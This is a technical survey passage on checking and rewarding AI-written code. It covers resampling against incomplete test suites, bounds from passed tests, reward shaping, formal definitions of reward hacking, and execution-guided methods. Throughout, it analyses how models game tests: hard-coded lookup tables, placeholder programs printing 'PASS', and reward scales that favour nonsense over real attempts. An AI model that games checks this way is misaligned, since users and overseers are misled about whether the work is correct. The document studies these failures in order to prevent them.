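A common way to use tests is to draw candidates until one passes. Each draw produces a correct program that passes with probability pa, a wrong program that passes with probability (1 − p)f, or a rejected program with probability R. The chance that the search stops at draw k with a correct program is Rᵏ⁻¹pa, and summing over all k gives pa/(1 − R). Since 1 − R = pa + (1 − p)f, this is the precision formula. Further draws therefore raise the chance of finding a program that passes, but not the chance that this program is correct.

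Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling for a range of language models. They generated at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks. They counted a program as passing if it passed the original tests, and as correct if it also passed the much larger suite in HumanEval+ or MBPP+. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that failed the larger suite. For many of the weaker models, the share of passing programs that were correct was below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy, so no amount of resampling would let them match it.

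Their theoretical model divides tasks into easy and hard, with values based on the results of Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. Llama's programs are correct 87% of the time on easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, and 13% of the time on hard ones. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. The precision formula gives an accuracy ceiling of 96% on easy tasks and 37% on hard ones. With unlimited attempts, Llama would end up with a correct program on 72% of all tasks, compared with 56% after one attempt. On the remaining 28%, it would deliver a wrong program that passes the tests.

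The share of false positives also rises as the search goes on. With these values, 84% of the programs that pass at the first attempt are correct, compared with 72% of those that pass eventually. The precision on any one task stays the same, but most easy tasks are finished after one attempt, so later attempts go mainly to hard ones. Stopping early can therefore be better even if computation is free. With these values, stopping after two attempts is best if a false positive does as much harm as a correct program does good, and stopping after one is best if it does twice as much harm. In the experiments, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models when a false positive did four times as much harm as a correct program did good.

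Stroebl and colleagues note that the effect comes largely from a subset of tasks with poor tests. The larger suites also have errors, and the researchers removed 28 MBPP+ tasks on which every program that passed the original tests failed the new ones. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are out of date, but the ceiling follows from the formula and applies to any model unless f is zero.

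They also remark that false negatives matter less than false positives, since a search can continue until it finds a correct program that the tests accept. This is true of a proof checker, which never accepts a wrong proof. With an incomplete suite, false negatives also do some harm, because the search is more likely to reach a false positive before it finds a correct program that passes. If the tests reject half of the correct programs, the 83% in the table falls to 71%.

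A better model can have a higher f. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that stronger models' wrong outputs pass fixed checks more often, and recommends measuring the error rates again whenever the model changes. This is compatible with the finding of Stroebl and colleagues, which concerns a different quantity. For example, a weak model might have p = 0.3 and f = 0.1, and a strong one p = 0.9 and f = 0.3. The strong model's mistakes are three times as likely to pass, but it makes so few that 97% of its passing programs are correct, compared with 81% for the weak model.

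The ceiling applies to a search that takes the first program to pass. Better tests raise it, and methods that compare the passing programs with one another, such as AlphaCode's grouping, may raise it too.

### What a number of passed tests proves

The precision formula requires estimates of p and f, which are often unavailable for a new task. A weaker statement is possible without them. Let q be a program's failure rate, the share of inputs on which it gives a wrong answer. If someone draws n test inputs at random after the program is finished, it passes them all with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

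q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The bound is 63% for 3 tests and 2.8% for 105 tests. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) gives roughly these numbers as the average tests per task in two real suites, with 3.1 for MBPP and 105.4 for MBPP+. Passing three tests is therefore very weak evidence that a program is correct, since a program that is wrong on 60% of inputs would still pass them 6% of the time.

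The bound means that a program with a failure rate above it would have had less than a 5% chance of passing, not that the program is correct with 95% probability. Nearly correct programs often pass. One that fails on 1% of inputs, for example, passes 105 random tests 35% of the time. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests.

The calculation also assumes that the test inputs are drawn independently from the inputs the program will receive in use. But people chose the MBPP tests by hand. A well-chosen edge case can reveal as much as many random inputs, and three similar examples may reveal little more than one. Independence is also doubtful when many runs come from the same code. Jahangirova and colleagues found no disappearing errors in 258,372 runs and calculated an upper limit of about 0.0014% for the rate, but the runs came from only 329 methods, and runs of the same method probably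 behave alike. If each method counts as one independent observation, the limit is about 1%.

Passing a test can be stronger evidence that a program is correct when the tester also has information about the program's internals. Voas and Miller argue that random testing alone cannot establish very high reliability in a reasonable time, because faults that show on very few inputs can survive almost any number of tests. They propose analysing the program for places where such faults could go undetected. If the analysis shows that any fault would cause a wrong answer on at least 10% of inputs, a faulty program would pass 105 random tests only about once in 64,000 tries. The argument depends on the changes deliberately made to the program during the analysis behaving like real faults, which Jahangirova and colleagues found they do not always do.

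Selecting from 100 candidates weakens the bound because it gives bad programs 100 chances to pass by luck. A union bound adds up these chances, so the probability that at least one candidate with a failure rate above q passes all n tests is at most 100 × (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% with n = 105 gives a bound of 7.0% on the failure rate, or 7.2% with the common approximation ln(2000)/105. The bound grows slowly with the number of candidates, and is still only about 15% for a million. With 3 tests and 100 candidates, it is 92%, which is almost no guarantee.

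These figures hold only if the candidates do not depend on the test inputs. The model may write any number of programs, as long as it has no information about the tests. Program C, the lookup table, breaks this condition because its author knew the inputs. It passes the tests with probability 1 and fails on every other input, so (1 − q)ⁿ does not give its chance of passing.

Applying the union bound to every program the model might have written would cover such programs too. With 256 possible characters, there are 256²⁰⁰ texts of 200 characters, and for 105 tests the upper bound on the failure rate is above 99.99%. This is valid but useless, and no bound that covers every program in the set could be useful, because the set includes lookup tables that pass every test and fail on almost all other inputs.

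Training on a suite's verdicts also breaks the condition, because the model's parameters gradually encode information about what the suite accepts. Zhang points out that an incomplete suite accepts the same wrong program every time. Its errors therefore don't average out over many updates, as random errors in a reward tend to.

Fresh hidden tests restore the original bound if they are drawn after training and selection, but they must also resemble the inputs in real use. If all hidden tests use lists shorter than ten elements, a program can use length to identify a test, answer it correctly, and do something else for longer lists, while still passing any number of such tests.

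### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

Rewards for intermediate results can speed up training, but they can also change what the model learns to do. Suppose a model gets 1 point for a program that passes the tests, and a bonus of 0.2 for every line that runs without an error. Ten lines of `x = 0` earn 2 points, twice the reward for passing the tests. In an early example, a system that received rewards for progress towards a goal on a simulated bicycle learned to ride in a loop and collect them repeatedly.

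Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids the problem. It starts from a potential, a function Φ that gives every state a score. For a code-writing model, the state can be the text so far. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is the change in the score,

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

in the notation of the lecture notes *Inverse RL*. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the discount, which makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, the bonus is simply the new score minus the old one.

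The following example uses a score of 0.3 once the start of a median function runs, 0.6 once its list is in order, and 0 for any finished program:

| Stage | Score | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Empty file | 0 | – |
| The start of the function runs | 0.3 | +0.3 |
| The list is in order | 0.6 | +0.3 |
| The program is finished | 0 | −0.6 |

The bonuses add up to zero. If the model deletes the sorting step and writes it again, it loses 0.3 and regains 0.3. A lookup table never has a list in order, so it gains 0.3 and then loses 0.3. For any sequence of T steps, the scores in between cancel, and the discounted total is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If every finished program has a score of zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting point. Every program for the same task therefore has the same amount added to its reward, so the best policy (the best way for the model to behave) stays the same.

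The zero at the end is easy to forget, but without it finished programs would keep their 0.6 for having sorted a list, and the bonus would favour programs that sort a list over correct programs that do not.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves a converse, that any bonus that is not a change in a potential may make a worse policy the best one. Such a bonus may still be harmless, but nobody can guarantee that from its form alone, without knowing more about the environment.

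The theorem applies to the best possible policy, which training may not reach. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that, for certain learning algorithms, the bonuses have the same effect as changing the initial estimates of how valuable each state is. They can therefore speed up learning, but a poorly chosen potential can slow it down.

The bonuses can help only if the algorithm credits them to the steps that earned them. The form of GRPO that gives each program a single reward doesn't do this. The −Φ(s₀) term is the same for the whole group, so it cancels, and the model still learns nothing from a group in which every program fails. A designer who wants failed programs to have different total rewards has to use a bonus that the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover.

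The theorem preserves whatever policy was best under the original reward, so it does not fix incomplete tests. If the test suite accepts lookup tables, writing one already earned as much reward as solving the task, and it still does after the bonuses are added.

### When a score is hackable

A broader question is whether raising one score can ever lower another. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the average total rewards that a policy π earns under two reward functions. The two functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies and an environment, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

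J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

One of the two rewards is normally the proxy, which is the score used in training, and the other is the true goal. For a code-writing model, the proxy might be passing the visible tests and the true goal might be writing a correct program. Suppose one version of a model writes a correct program 30% of the time and otherwise fails the tests. Another version writes a correct program 20% of the time and a lookup table of the expected outputs 40% of the time. The pass rate rises from 30% to 60% while the share of correct programs falls from 30% to 20%, so the pair of rewards is hackable. The same is true of any incomplete test suite if the model can shift probability freely between programs.

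Scoring some kinds of failure higher than others can make a reward hackable even when the tests are perfect. On CodeRL's scale, a model that passes 20% of the time (+1.0) and otherwise writes code that does not compile (−1.0) averages −0.6. A model that always writes code that runs but never passes averages −0.3, so it scores higher.

Skalse and colleagues show that hackability is hard to avoid. In their example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 point to the owner. The proxy reward gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. If the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms, the two reward functions are unhackable, since no choice of rooms beats another on the proxy while being worse for the owner. They become hackable if the robot may also act at random. Cleaning the attic and the bedroom on 70% of days, and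 nothing on the others, averages 1.4 points on both scores. This beats cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen every day on the proxy, where that policy gets 1 point, but is worse for the owner, who would get 2.

Over the set of all randomised policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or one of them treats all policies as equal. Potential-based bonuses fit this result because adding the same amount to every policy's reward leaves the order unchanged. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the theorem and notes that it already holds for sufficiently large sets of policies. For finite sets, it corrects a more hopeful theorem. Under a mild condition, there is always some proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward without being hackable. A language model assigns a probability to every possible program, and training can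 adjust these probabilities in very small steps, so the less hopeful theorem fits training. But when a program is chosen from a fixed list of candidates, an incomplete suite does no harm if the list happens to contain no false positives.

The definition by Skalse and colleagues covers what could happen, whether or not training would lead to it. They call it conservative and leave open whether a hackable proxy might be safe under limited optimisation. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to practice. It starts from a base policy, such as the model before training, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

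What counts as a failure depends on how reward hacking is defined. Suppose training raises the share of correct programs from 30% to 35%, and the trained model also writes lookup tables 25% of the time. This is not reward hacking by the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, because the model has improved on the base policy. The lookup tables are still gaming, and a user who relied on the tests would accept them along with the correct programs.

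## Experiments that use run-time results to choose between programs

Since 2018, researchers have tested how well run-time results pick out correct programs, first for database queries and later for general code.

### Dropping queries that fail

In *Robust Text-to-SQL Generation with Execution-Guided Decoding*, Wang, Tatwawadi and colleagues (2018) used models far smaller than today's to turn questions into SQL queries. Some of these models used beam search, which extends several partial queries in parallel and keeps the k most probable at each step. Execution-guided decoding runs the partial queries on the database whenever they can run, drops those that raise an error or return no rows, and continues with the k most probable of the rest.

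In one example, a user asks how long Joyce Jacobs portrayed her character. The unguided model's query searched for her name in the column of characters, where no row matches. With the check, the model's query correctly searched the column of actors. The rule about empty results assumes that every question has an answer in the table. If a company has hired nobody this year, the correct query for this year's new staff returns nothing, and the decoder would replace it with a wrong query that returns something.

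On WikiSQL, a set of about 80,000 questions about Wikipedia tables, the check raised the accuracy of the best model from 78.4% to 83.8%. Much of the gain came from checking each condition as soon as the model wrote it; without those checks, accuracy was 80.2%.

Execution errors fell much further, from 10.7% of queries to 0.01%. About half of the queries that used to fail became correct, and the other half ran but were still wrong. Wrong queries that ran therefore rose from 10.9% to 16.2% of the total. With the check, the share of running queries that were correct fell from 88% to 84%. Running without an error became weaker evidence of correctness because the decoder was now selecting queries that ran.

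The check was less helpful for a model that wrote more complex queries about flights. Wang and colleagues could apply it only to that model's finished queries. This cut errors from 10.5% to 6.3% and raised accuracy by 0.9 points.

### Showing the model what its next lines would do

A decoder that only drops failing code makes no use of the values in a successful run. Lavon, Katz and Wolf (2025), in *Execution Guided Line-by-Line Code Generation*, put those values in the model's prompt. Their method, EG-CFG, repeats the following steps for each line of a Python program:

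1. The model samples three possible continuations of the program, each a few lines long.
2. The system trims each continuation until it parses, removes duplicates, and runs the rest on all the tests for the task.
3. It adds the continuations and their execution traces to the prompt. These traces also include function calls, returned values and any errors.
4. The model writes the next line, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using a mixture of its predictions with and without the traces.

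The mixing rule is called classifier-free guidance. Let p be the prompt without the traces, p′ the prompt with them, and M(w | p) the probability that the model assigns to w as the next token. The score of w is

log M(w | p) + γ [log M(w | p′) − log M(w | p)].

The number γ controls how strongly the traces influence the choice. At 0 they have no effect, and at 1 the model uses only its predictions with the traces. Above 1, the rule exaggerates whatever difference the traces make. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the right one has a probability of 20% without the traces and 40% with them:

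| γ | Right token | Wrong token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 71% |
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 83% | 17% |

EG-CFG always picks the most probable token, so in this example the traces change the program only at γ = 3.

The prompt contains the tests with their expected results, the traces come from running those tests, and the search stops at the first program that passes them all. If none passes, the system tries other settings. Lavon and colleagues used six sampling temperatures (which control how varied the continuations are), four continuation lengths, two prompts and four values of γ, so a task can have up to 192 attempts. One of the prompts includes an instruction to write as many lines as possible, so that the beginning of a function is more often a valid program. With DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, a task took 271 seconds on average, even with the attempts running in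 parallel.

The continuations can be up to eight lines long, enough to finish many short functions. In the paper's example, both continuations are complete functions. On tasks this short, EG-CFG is partly a way to show the model finished drafts and their run-time results.

### How much of the gain survives more tests

Lavon and colleagues tested EG-CFG on MBPP and on MBPP-ET, which has the same tasks with more tests. They also ran two earlier methods on the same models. MapCoder divides the work of writing and refining a program among several instances of a model, and MGDebugger repairs finished programs using test results and execution traces that the model predicts. The last column below is based on the assumption that a program has to pass the original tests to pass MBPP-ET.

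| Model | Method | MBPP | MBPP-ET | Share of passing programs that fail MBPP-ET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Ordinary prompting | 82.8% | 64.8% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | MGDebugger | 86.8% | 64.8% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | MapCoder | 87.2% | 69.6% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | EG-CFG | 96.6% | 73.0% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | Ordinary prompting | 49.4% | 42.6% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | MGDebugger | 70.4% | 44.6% | 37% |
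| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | MapCoder | 55.2% | 46.2% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | EG-CFG | 83.2% | 59.8% | 28% |

With DeepSeek-V3, EG-CFG scored 96.6% on the tests it was shown (MBPP) and 73.0% on the larger set (MBPP-ET). DeepSeek-V3 also drops by 18 points with ordinary prompting, so the gains over ordinary prompting are more informative than the drop. EG-CFG gained 13.8 points on MBPP and 8.2 on MBPP-ET with DeepSeek-V3, and 33.8 and 17.2 with the small model. Between half and three-fifths of the improvement therefore remained on the larger set. MGDebugger, with the small model, gained 21 points on MBPP but only 2 on MBPP-ET.

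Methods that score the same on visible tests can also score differently when more tests are added. With DeepSeek-V3, EG-CFG and MapCoder both scored 96.95% on HumanEval, but on the version with more tests, EG-CFG scored 87.2% and MapCoder scored 81.7%.

Errors in the tests could explain some of these drops. With DeepSeek-V3, EG-CFG failed 17 of the 500 MBPP tasks. Lavon and colleagues found by hand that nine of these had invalid tests and that EG-CFG's programs for them were correct. Counting those nine would raise its score to 98.4%. They do not report a similar check of MBPP-ET. Wrong expected results there would lower every method's score and hide part of EG-CFG's gain, because a correct program that EG-CFG found and ordinary prompting missed would still fail. It is therefore unknown how much of the drops comes from wrong tests and how much from wrong programs.

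A wrong test can also steer the model away from correct code. In the paper's example, the task is to find the first letter that appears only once in a string, but one test gives "c" as the expected output for "aabc". A correct continuation returns "b", so its trace looks like a failure.

The small model's results with parts of EG-CFG removed give some idea of where the gain comes from:

| Version | MBPP | MBPP-ET |
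|---|---|---|
| Full EG-CFG | 83.2% | 59.8% |
| Final values of the variables instead of full traces | 76.4% | 51.2% |
| γ fixed at 1 | 75.2% | 48.2% |
| One continuation instead of several | 58.2% | 43.6% |
| Ordinary prompting | 49.4% | 42.6% |

The second row gives the most direct evidence on intermediate execution signals. Full traces added 6.8 points on MBPP and 8.6 on MBPP-ET compared with the final values alone, so information from inside the run helped. However, this result comes from one small model on short functions. Fixing γ at 1 also leaves fewer settings to try, so part of the resulting drop may come from having fewer attempts.

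The experiment lacks a baseline that draws the same number of ordinary samples and returns the first that passes. Resampling alone would raise the MBPP score, as Stroebl and colleagues' model predicts. The version with one continuation gained only 9 points, which suggests that repeated attempts explain a small part of the improvement, but its attempts probably varied less than ordinary samples would.

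Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) made a comparison of this kind for mathematics problems in *More Programs or More Rolls?* They had language models write programs that organise calls to another model, for example by drafting and checking an answer or by voting among several. One group contained eight of these programs and a simple baseline, and the other contained nine identical copies of the baseline. After 27 runs per problem, each group had solved 98.7% of the 386 problems at least once. Even among the identical copies, picking the one with the best record on each problem appeared to gain 2.16 points, all of it due to chance. The result may not carry over to code, but it shows how easily the effect of extra attempts can be mistaken for the effect of a better method.

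### Running and being right

Xu and colleagues also examined programs that write SQL, and traced some of the failures to mechanisms that the programs implemented badly or never activated. A repair step designed to activate only after an error does nothing when a wrong query runs without one, so its value depends on how often that happens.

*Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar gap for programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the computers that control industrial machinery. A PLC repeatedly reads its inputs, runs its program and updates its outputs, and each cycle is called a scan. The researchers assembled 301 tasks with hidden reference programs and compared every output with the reference's after every scan. Eight models, each used with four generation methods, produced 9,632 results. Of these, 84.0% compiled and 72.1% matched the reference throughout.

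The gap was larger for longer programs. With direct prompting, it was 3.7 points when the reference had at most 20 lines and 24.1 points when it had more than 80. A version of a system called LLM4PLC had the highest compilation rate, 90.5%, and 74.4% of its results matched the reference. A version of Agents4PLC compiled less often (88.2%) but matched the reference more often (76.3%).

One of the failures was in a shift register, which stores four bits, Q0 to Q3. When a new bit D0 arrives, each stored bit should move one place along:

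```
Q3 := Q2;  Q2 := Q1;  Q1 := Q0;  Q0 := D0;    right order
Q0 := D0;  Q1 := Q0;  Q2 := Q1;  Q3 := Q2;    GPT-4o's order
```

If the register holds 1111 and a 0 arrives, the first version gives 0111. The second copies the new bit into all four places and gives 0000. In the test, the outputs differed for two scans, and then a reset made them equal again. A grader that compared only the final outputs would have accepted GPT-4o's program.

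Checking only the final scan missed 98 of the 157 wrong programs that compiled and ran. Checking every fifth scan, plus the first and last, missed 34. In 144 cases, the outputs differed from the reference and later agreed with it again.

Jahangirova and colleagues found that examining intermediate results inside short Java methods revealed almost nothing that the output did not. Intermediate results are more useful for a PLC, which keeps its state from scan to scan and can recover from an error before the test ends. The outputs after each scan are also part of the task, because they control the machinery. Comparing them therefore does not reject a correct program for using a different method, whereas comparing sorted lists would reject program D for that reason.

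Shen, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *More with Less*, studied programs that a system had already repaired using run-time results. Three models translated 30 scientific programs between parallel computing frameworks. The system accepted a translation if it exited normally and printed no failure message, and otherwise sent it back for up to nine repairs. This system and an older one together produced 999 translations, of which 70.1% passed this check. A language model then reviewed the translations more strictly and rejected 117 that had passed, leaving 58.4% of the total.

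Of the 117, 31 were placeholders, such as a program that filled its output with zeros. These count as gaming. Another 28 had numerical errors. In 25, the translation left out the code that checked the results, and one of these still printed "PASS". Such a translation may still compute the right result, but a printed "PASS" is not evidence that it did. The counts do not separate first drafts from repaired versions, so they do not show whether the repair loop encouraged placeholders or skipped checks.

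The 58.4% is also uncertain. The reviewer, DeepSeek V4 Flash, had written some of the translations itself and was told to reject any output it could not verify, so some of the 117 may be correct programs that print too little. It accepted none of the translations that had failed the first check, but this is weak evidence that the first check made no mistakes, because the reviewer had to treat any explicit failure message as decisive.

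The table compares the three studies. The last column gives the share of programs passing the weaker check that failed the stricter one.

| Programs | Weaker check | Pass it | Pass the stricter check | Wrong among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL queries, ordinary decoding | Runs without an error | 89.3% | 78.4% | 12% |
| SQL queries, execution-guided | Runs without an error | 99.99% | 83.8% | 16% |
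| PLC programs | Compiles | 84.0% | 72.1% | 14% |
| Scientific translations | Exits normally, prints no failure message | 70.1% | 58.4% | 17% |

The last figures are probably similar by coincidence, since the tasks, models and checks all differ. But between one in eight and one in six of the programs that passed the weaker check were wrong, which is too many for a grader to accept a program just because it passed that check.

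### Choosing with the model's own tests

A stricter check needs expected results, and a model can write those too. In CycleGen, a PLC system built by Chen and colleagues, the model first writes tests from the task description. It then writes five programs in a separate context, without access to the tests. The system tries once to repair each program that does not compile, runs the tests on all those that compile, and picks the program that does best. The approach draws on CodeT, an earlier system that uses generated tests to select programs.

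| Program returned | Matches the reference | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| The only one written | 74.6% | 1,929 |
| The first of five that compiles | 79.9% | 9,740 |
| The first that compiles, after repairs | 81.7% | 11,922 |
| The one that does best on the model's tests, after repairs | 83.3% | 18,197 |

Most of the improvement came from having five programs and a compiler. The model's tests added 1.6 points and increased the token count by half. Out of 2,408 choices, the tests changed 49 from wrong to right and 10 from right to wrong.

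At least one of the five programs behaved correctly in 86.4% of cases, so a perfect selector could have scored about three points higher. With eight programs, the figure rose to 87.6%, but CycleGen's own score fell by 0.2 points. Some of the extra programs were correct, but the tests did not pick them out.

The model's tests contained many errors. In a trial on 24 tasks, Chen and colleagues ran 138 of its test suites on the reference programs. The expected outputs were right for 84% of the scans, but the reference programs fully passed only 75 of the suites. A system that required a full pass would often have rejected correct programs. CycleGen instead ranks the candidates, so a wrong expected value does no harm if it affects every candidate equally.

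### Choosing by agreement

AlphaCode groups programs by their output, which requires no expected values. On the input [3, 2, 1], the largest group would be the median programs A and D, which are both correct.

Whether this works depends on how the wrong answers are spread. Suppose 40% of a model's programs give the right answer on some input. If the other 60% are spread evenly over three wrong answers, each gets 20%, and with enough candidates the right answer almost always forms the largest group. If the other 60% all give the same wrong answer because the model misread the task, the wrong group is larger 68% of the time with five candidates and nearly always with a hundred, so drawing more candidates makes the choice worse. Model-written tests have a similar weakness, because the model may misread the task the same way when writing the tests and the code, even if it writes them in separate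 contexts.

Neither method can separate programs that behave alike on the chosen inputs. In 15 of the cases where CycleGen picked a wrong program over a right one, the two had tied on the model's tests. In 13 of these ties, the two programs gave identical outputs on every scored test. Separating them would have required a new input, since neither better expected values nor counting how many programs agreed would have helped.

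### Judges that see the program run

A web page or a game rarely has one correct output, so developers often ask people or models which of two programs is better. *BIGCODEARENA* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) collected about 4,700 votes from people who could run and try both programs. It then asked 15 models to predict whether people preferred the first program, the second or neither. Each model judged once from the code alone and once with the results of running it, such as text logs and screenshots.

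Run-time results improved the predictions of 13 models. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 54.6% to 63.8%, and that of the best judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, rose from 58.7% to 66.2%. The gains were largest for diagrams and games, where it is hard to tell from the code what will appear on the screen. On diagrams, Qwen's accuracy rose by 20 points.

The other two models got worse, with InternVL3-78B falling from 57.3% to 46.8% and the smaller InternVL3-38B from 55.9% to 48.0%. Both became less accurate on web pages, games and diagrams but more accurate on algorithmic problems, by 3.8 and 4.9 points. The output for such problems is often plain text, so they may have had trouble with the screenshots and not with run-time results in general. Zhuo and colleagues likewise suspect that some models are unreliable when combining text and images.

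These scores measure agreement with people's preferences, not correctness. The voters had access to the running programs, so a judge that receives the results has more of the information behind their votes, and some improvement was to be expected. The judges also received only the first screenshot of an interactive program, while the voters could click and play, so a game that crashes at the first key press could look fine to a judge.

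## Experiments that reward intermediate results during training

Training a model on a score, unlike using the score to choose among finished programs, changes the model, so a flaw in the score can affect every program it writes afterward. Researchers have still tried rewarding intermediate results, because a model learns very little from a single pass or fail.

### Why a final verdict is a sparse reward

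Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a group of programs that all get the same reward. With groups of 16, if the model solves a problem 5% of the time, every program fails in 44% of groups. If it solves the problem 1% of the time, every program fails in 85%. The hardest problems therefore contribute little, although the model has the most to learn from them. Problems it always solves contribute nothing.

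In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on about 7,400 competition problems, and let it revise each program up to three times. With a reward of 1 for passing all the tests and 0 otherwise, 60% to 70% of groups typically gave no signal.

A single score also doesn't show which lines are good and which are bad. If a forty-line program fails because of its last line, training makes all forty lines less likely. A finer score for the finished program helps only with the first problem. Scores for individual steps could help with both, but someone has to decide how to score each step.

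### Partial credit for finished programs

In the benchmark used in *SecureCodeRL*, about 60% of failing programs printed a wrong answer and about 25% printed nothing. A binary reward scores both the same as a syntax error. SecureCodeRL separates them by giving 0.2 for parsing, 0.4 for running, 0.6 for printing anything and up to 1 for passing tests.

This scale, like CodeRL's, can make it safer not to attempt the task. Suppose a model's real attempts pass every test 30% of the time and crash otherwise. They earn 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44 on average, while a program that prints nonsense always earns 0.6. Real attempts that crash when they fail earn more than nonsense only if they succeed more than half the time. These figures are calculated from the published scale, not reported results, and they depend on how the attempts fail. If the failed attempts printed a wrong answer instead of crashing,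 the average would be 0.72.

The SecureCodeRL experiment tested each model on 20 problems, too few to show whether models respond this way. After two rounds of reinforcement learning, 60% of the programs parsed, up from 45%, and one program passed at least one test. Two other training runs lowered the share that parsed to 15% and 25%. The experiment did not include a run with a binary reward for comparison.

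The reported average rewards also don't fit the scale. The total reward is 0.6 times the functional score plus 0.4 times a security score, and every program got full marks for security. The model's average reward before reinforcement learning was 0.40, so its average functional score must have been about zero. But 45% of its programs parsed, and each of those should have earned at least 0.2. The averages may come from a different functional score, such as the share of tests passed.

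Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COBALT*, encountered a similar problem with the share of tests passed. Their method gives a model earlier attempts at a problem, together with a test result, and rewards it for the next program. In preliminary studies, they found that rewarding the continuous pass rate led models to keep producing partly correct programs. They give no figures for this. Their remedy is a scale with large gaps:

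- 1.0 for passing every test
- 0.2 for passing at least half
- 0 for passing fewer than half, but at least one
- −0.1 for passing none

The table compares the average rewards of three ways a model might behave. All the figures are calculations.

| Reward | Passes everything 30% of the time, otherwise crashes | Always prints nonsense | Always passes half the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
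| Share of tests passed | 0.30 | 0 | 0.50 |
| SecureCodeRL, function only | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| COBALT, correctness only | 0.23 | −0.10 | 0.20 |

Of the three partial-credit scales, only COBALT's favours the real attempt over the half-right program, and the margin is slight. COBALT's complete reward reverses that order. It adds a tenth of the improvement in pass rate over the best earlier program and caps the total at 1. A fully correct program already scores 1, so the addition helps only imperfect programs. If the earlier programs passed no tests, the half-right program gets 0.25 and the real attempt averages 0.23, leaving aside some points for format. The real attempt then needs a 32% chance of success to score higher on average, compared with 50% under the plain pass rate, so the incentive to settle for a half-right program is weaker but remains.

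COBALT raised the accuracy of two 8-billion-parameter models on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent competition problems, from 22.7% to 31.7% and from 32.3% to 38.5%. These gains come from the whole method, and Chen and colleagues did not publish a comparison between their scale and the plain pass rate.

### Why easy tests dominate the pass rate

Wang and colleagues did make such a comparison, and they offer an explanation for why the pass rate can mislead. Most tests for a typical problem are easy, meaning that over 80% of the model's programs pass them. Even before training, more than 90% of the tests were easy in 53% of their problems. Passing more easy tests can therefore raise a program's pass rate more than making progress on difficult ones.

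In one example, a suite has 100 easy tests, which 95% of programs pass, and 10 difficult ones, which 20% pass. Candidate A passes 90 easy tests and no difficult ones. Candidate B passes 50 easy tests and 5 difficult ones. A's overall pass rate is 82% and B's is 50%, so A gets the larger reward, although only B has made progress on the difficult tests.

Giving difficult tests more weight isn't enough, because the easy ones are so numerous. With weights of 0.15 for an easy test and 0.67 for a difficult one, A still wins by 13.5 points to about 11. VeRPO, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, also divides each weight by the number of tests of similar difficulty. For test j, which a share ρⱼ of the programs pass, the weight is

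wⱼ = exp(−αρⱼ) / (N(ρⱼ) + δ).

Here N(ρⱼ) is a smoothed count of the tests with a pass rate near ρⱼ, α sets how strongly difficulty matters, and δ is a small constant that keeps the division stable. In the example, an easy test is now worth 0.0015 and a difficult one 0.067, so A gets 0.14 and B gets 0.41. VeRPO then adds a binary reward for passing the whole suite.

The table gives the share of problems solved, on Codeforces (a competition website) and LiveCodeBench, after training with different rewards.

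| Reward | Codeforces | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 31.6% | 30.5% |
| Binary, cut by 5% for each attempt used | 34.7% | 30.6% |
| Pass rate alone | 29.4% | 29.6% |
| Pass rate plus the binary reward | 35.8% | 32.0% |
| VeRPO's weights alone | 37.6% | 31.1% |
| VeRPO's weights plus the binary reward | 40.4% | 33.1% |

The pass rate alone did worse than the binary reward on both, and on one of the three other benchmarks. On the remaining two it did better by less than half a point, so the harm is less consistent than Wang and colleagues suggest. Adding the pass rate to the binary reward helped slightly. The headline gain of 8.8 points on Codeforces is the difference between the first and last rows, but about 3 of those points had already been gained in the second row, without any partial credit. Wang and colleagues give no error ranges, so differences of a point may be noise.

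Wasting a smaller share of groups does not by itself make a reward good. The plain pass rate also gave far more groups a signal than the binary reward did, but the model trained on it solved fewer Codeforces problems.

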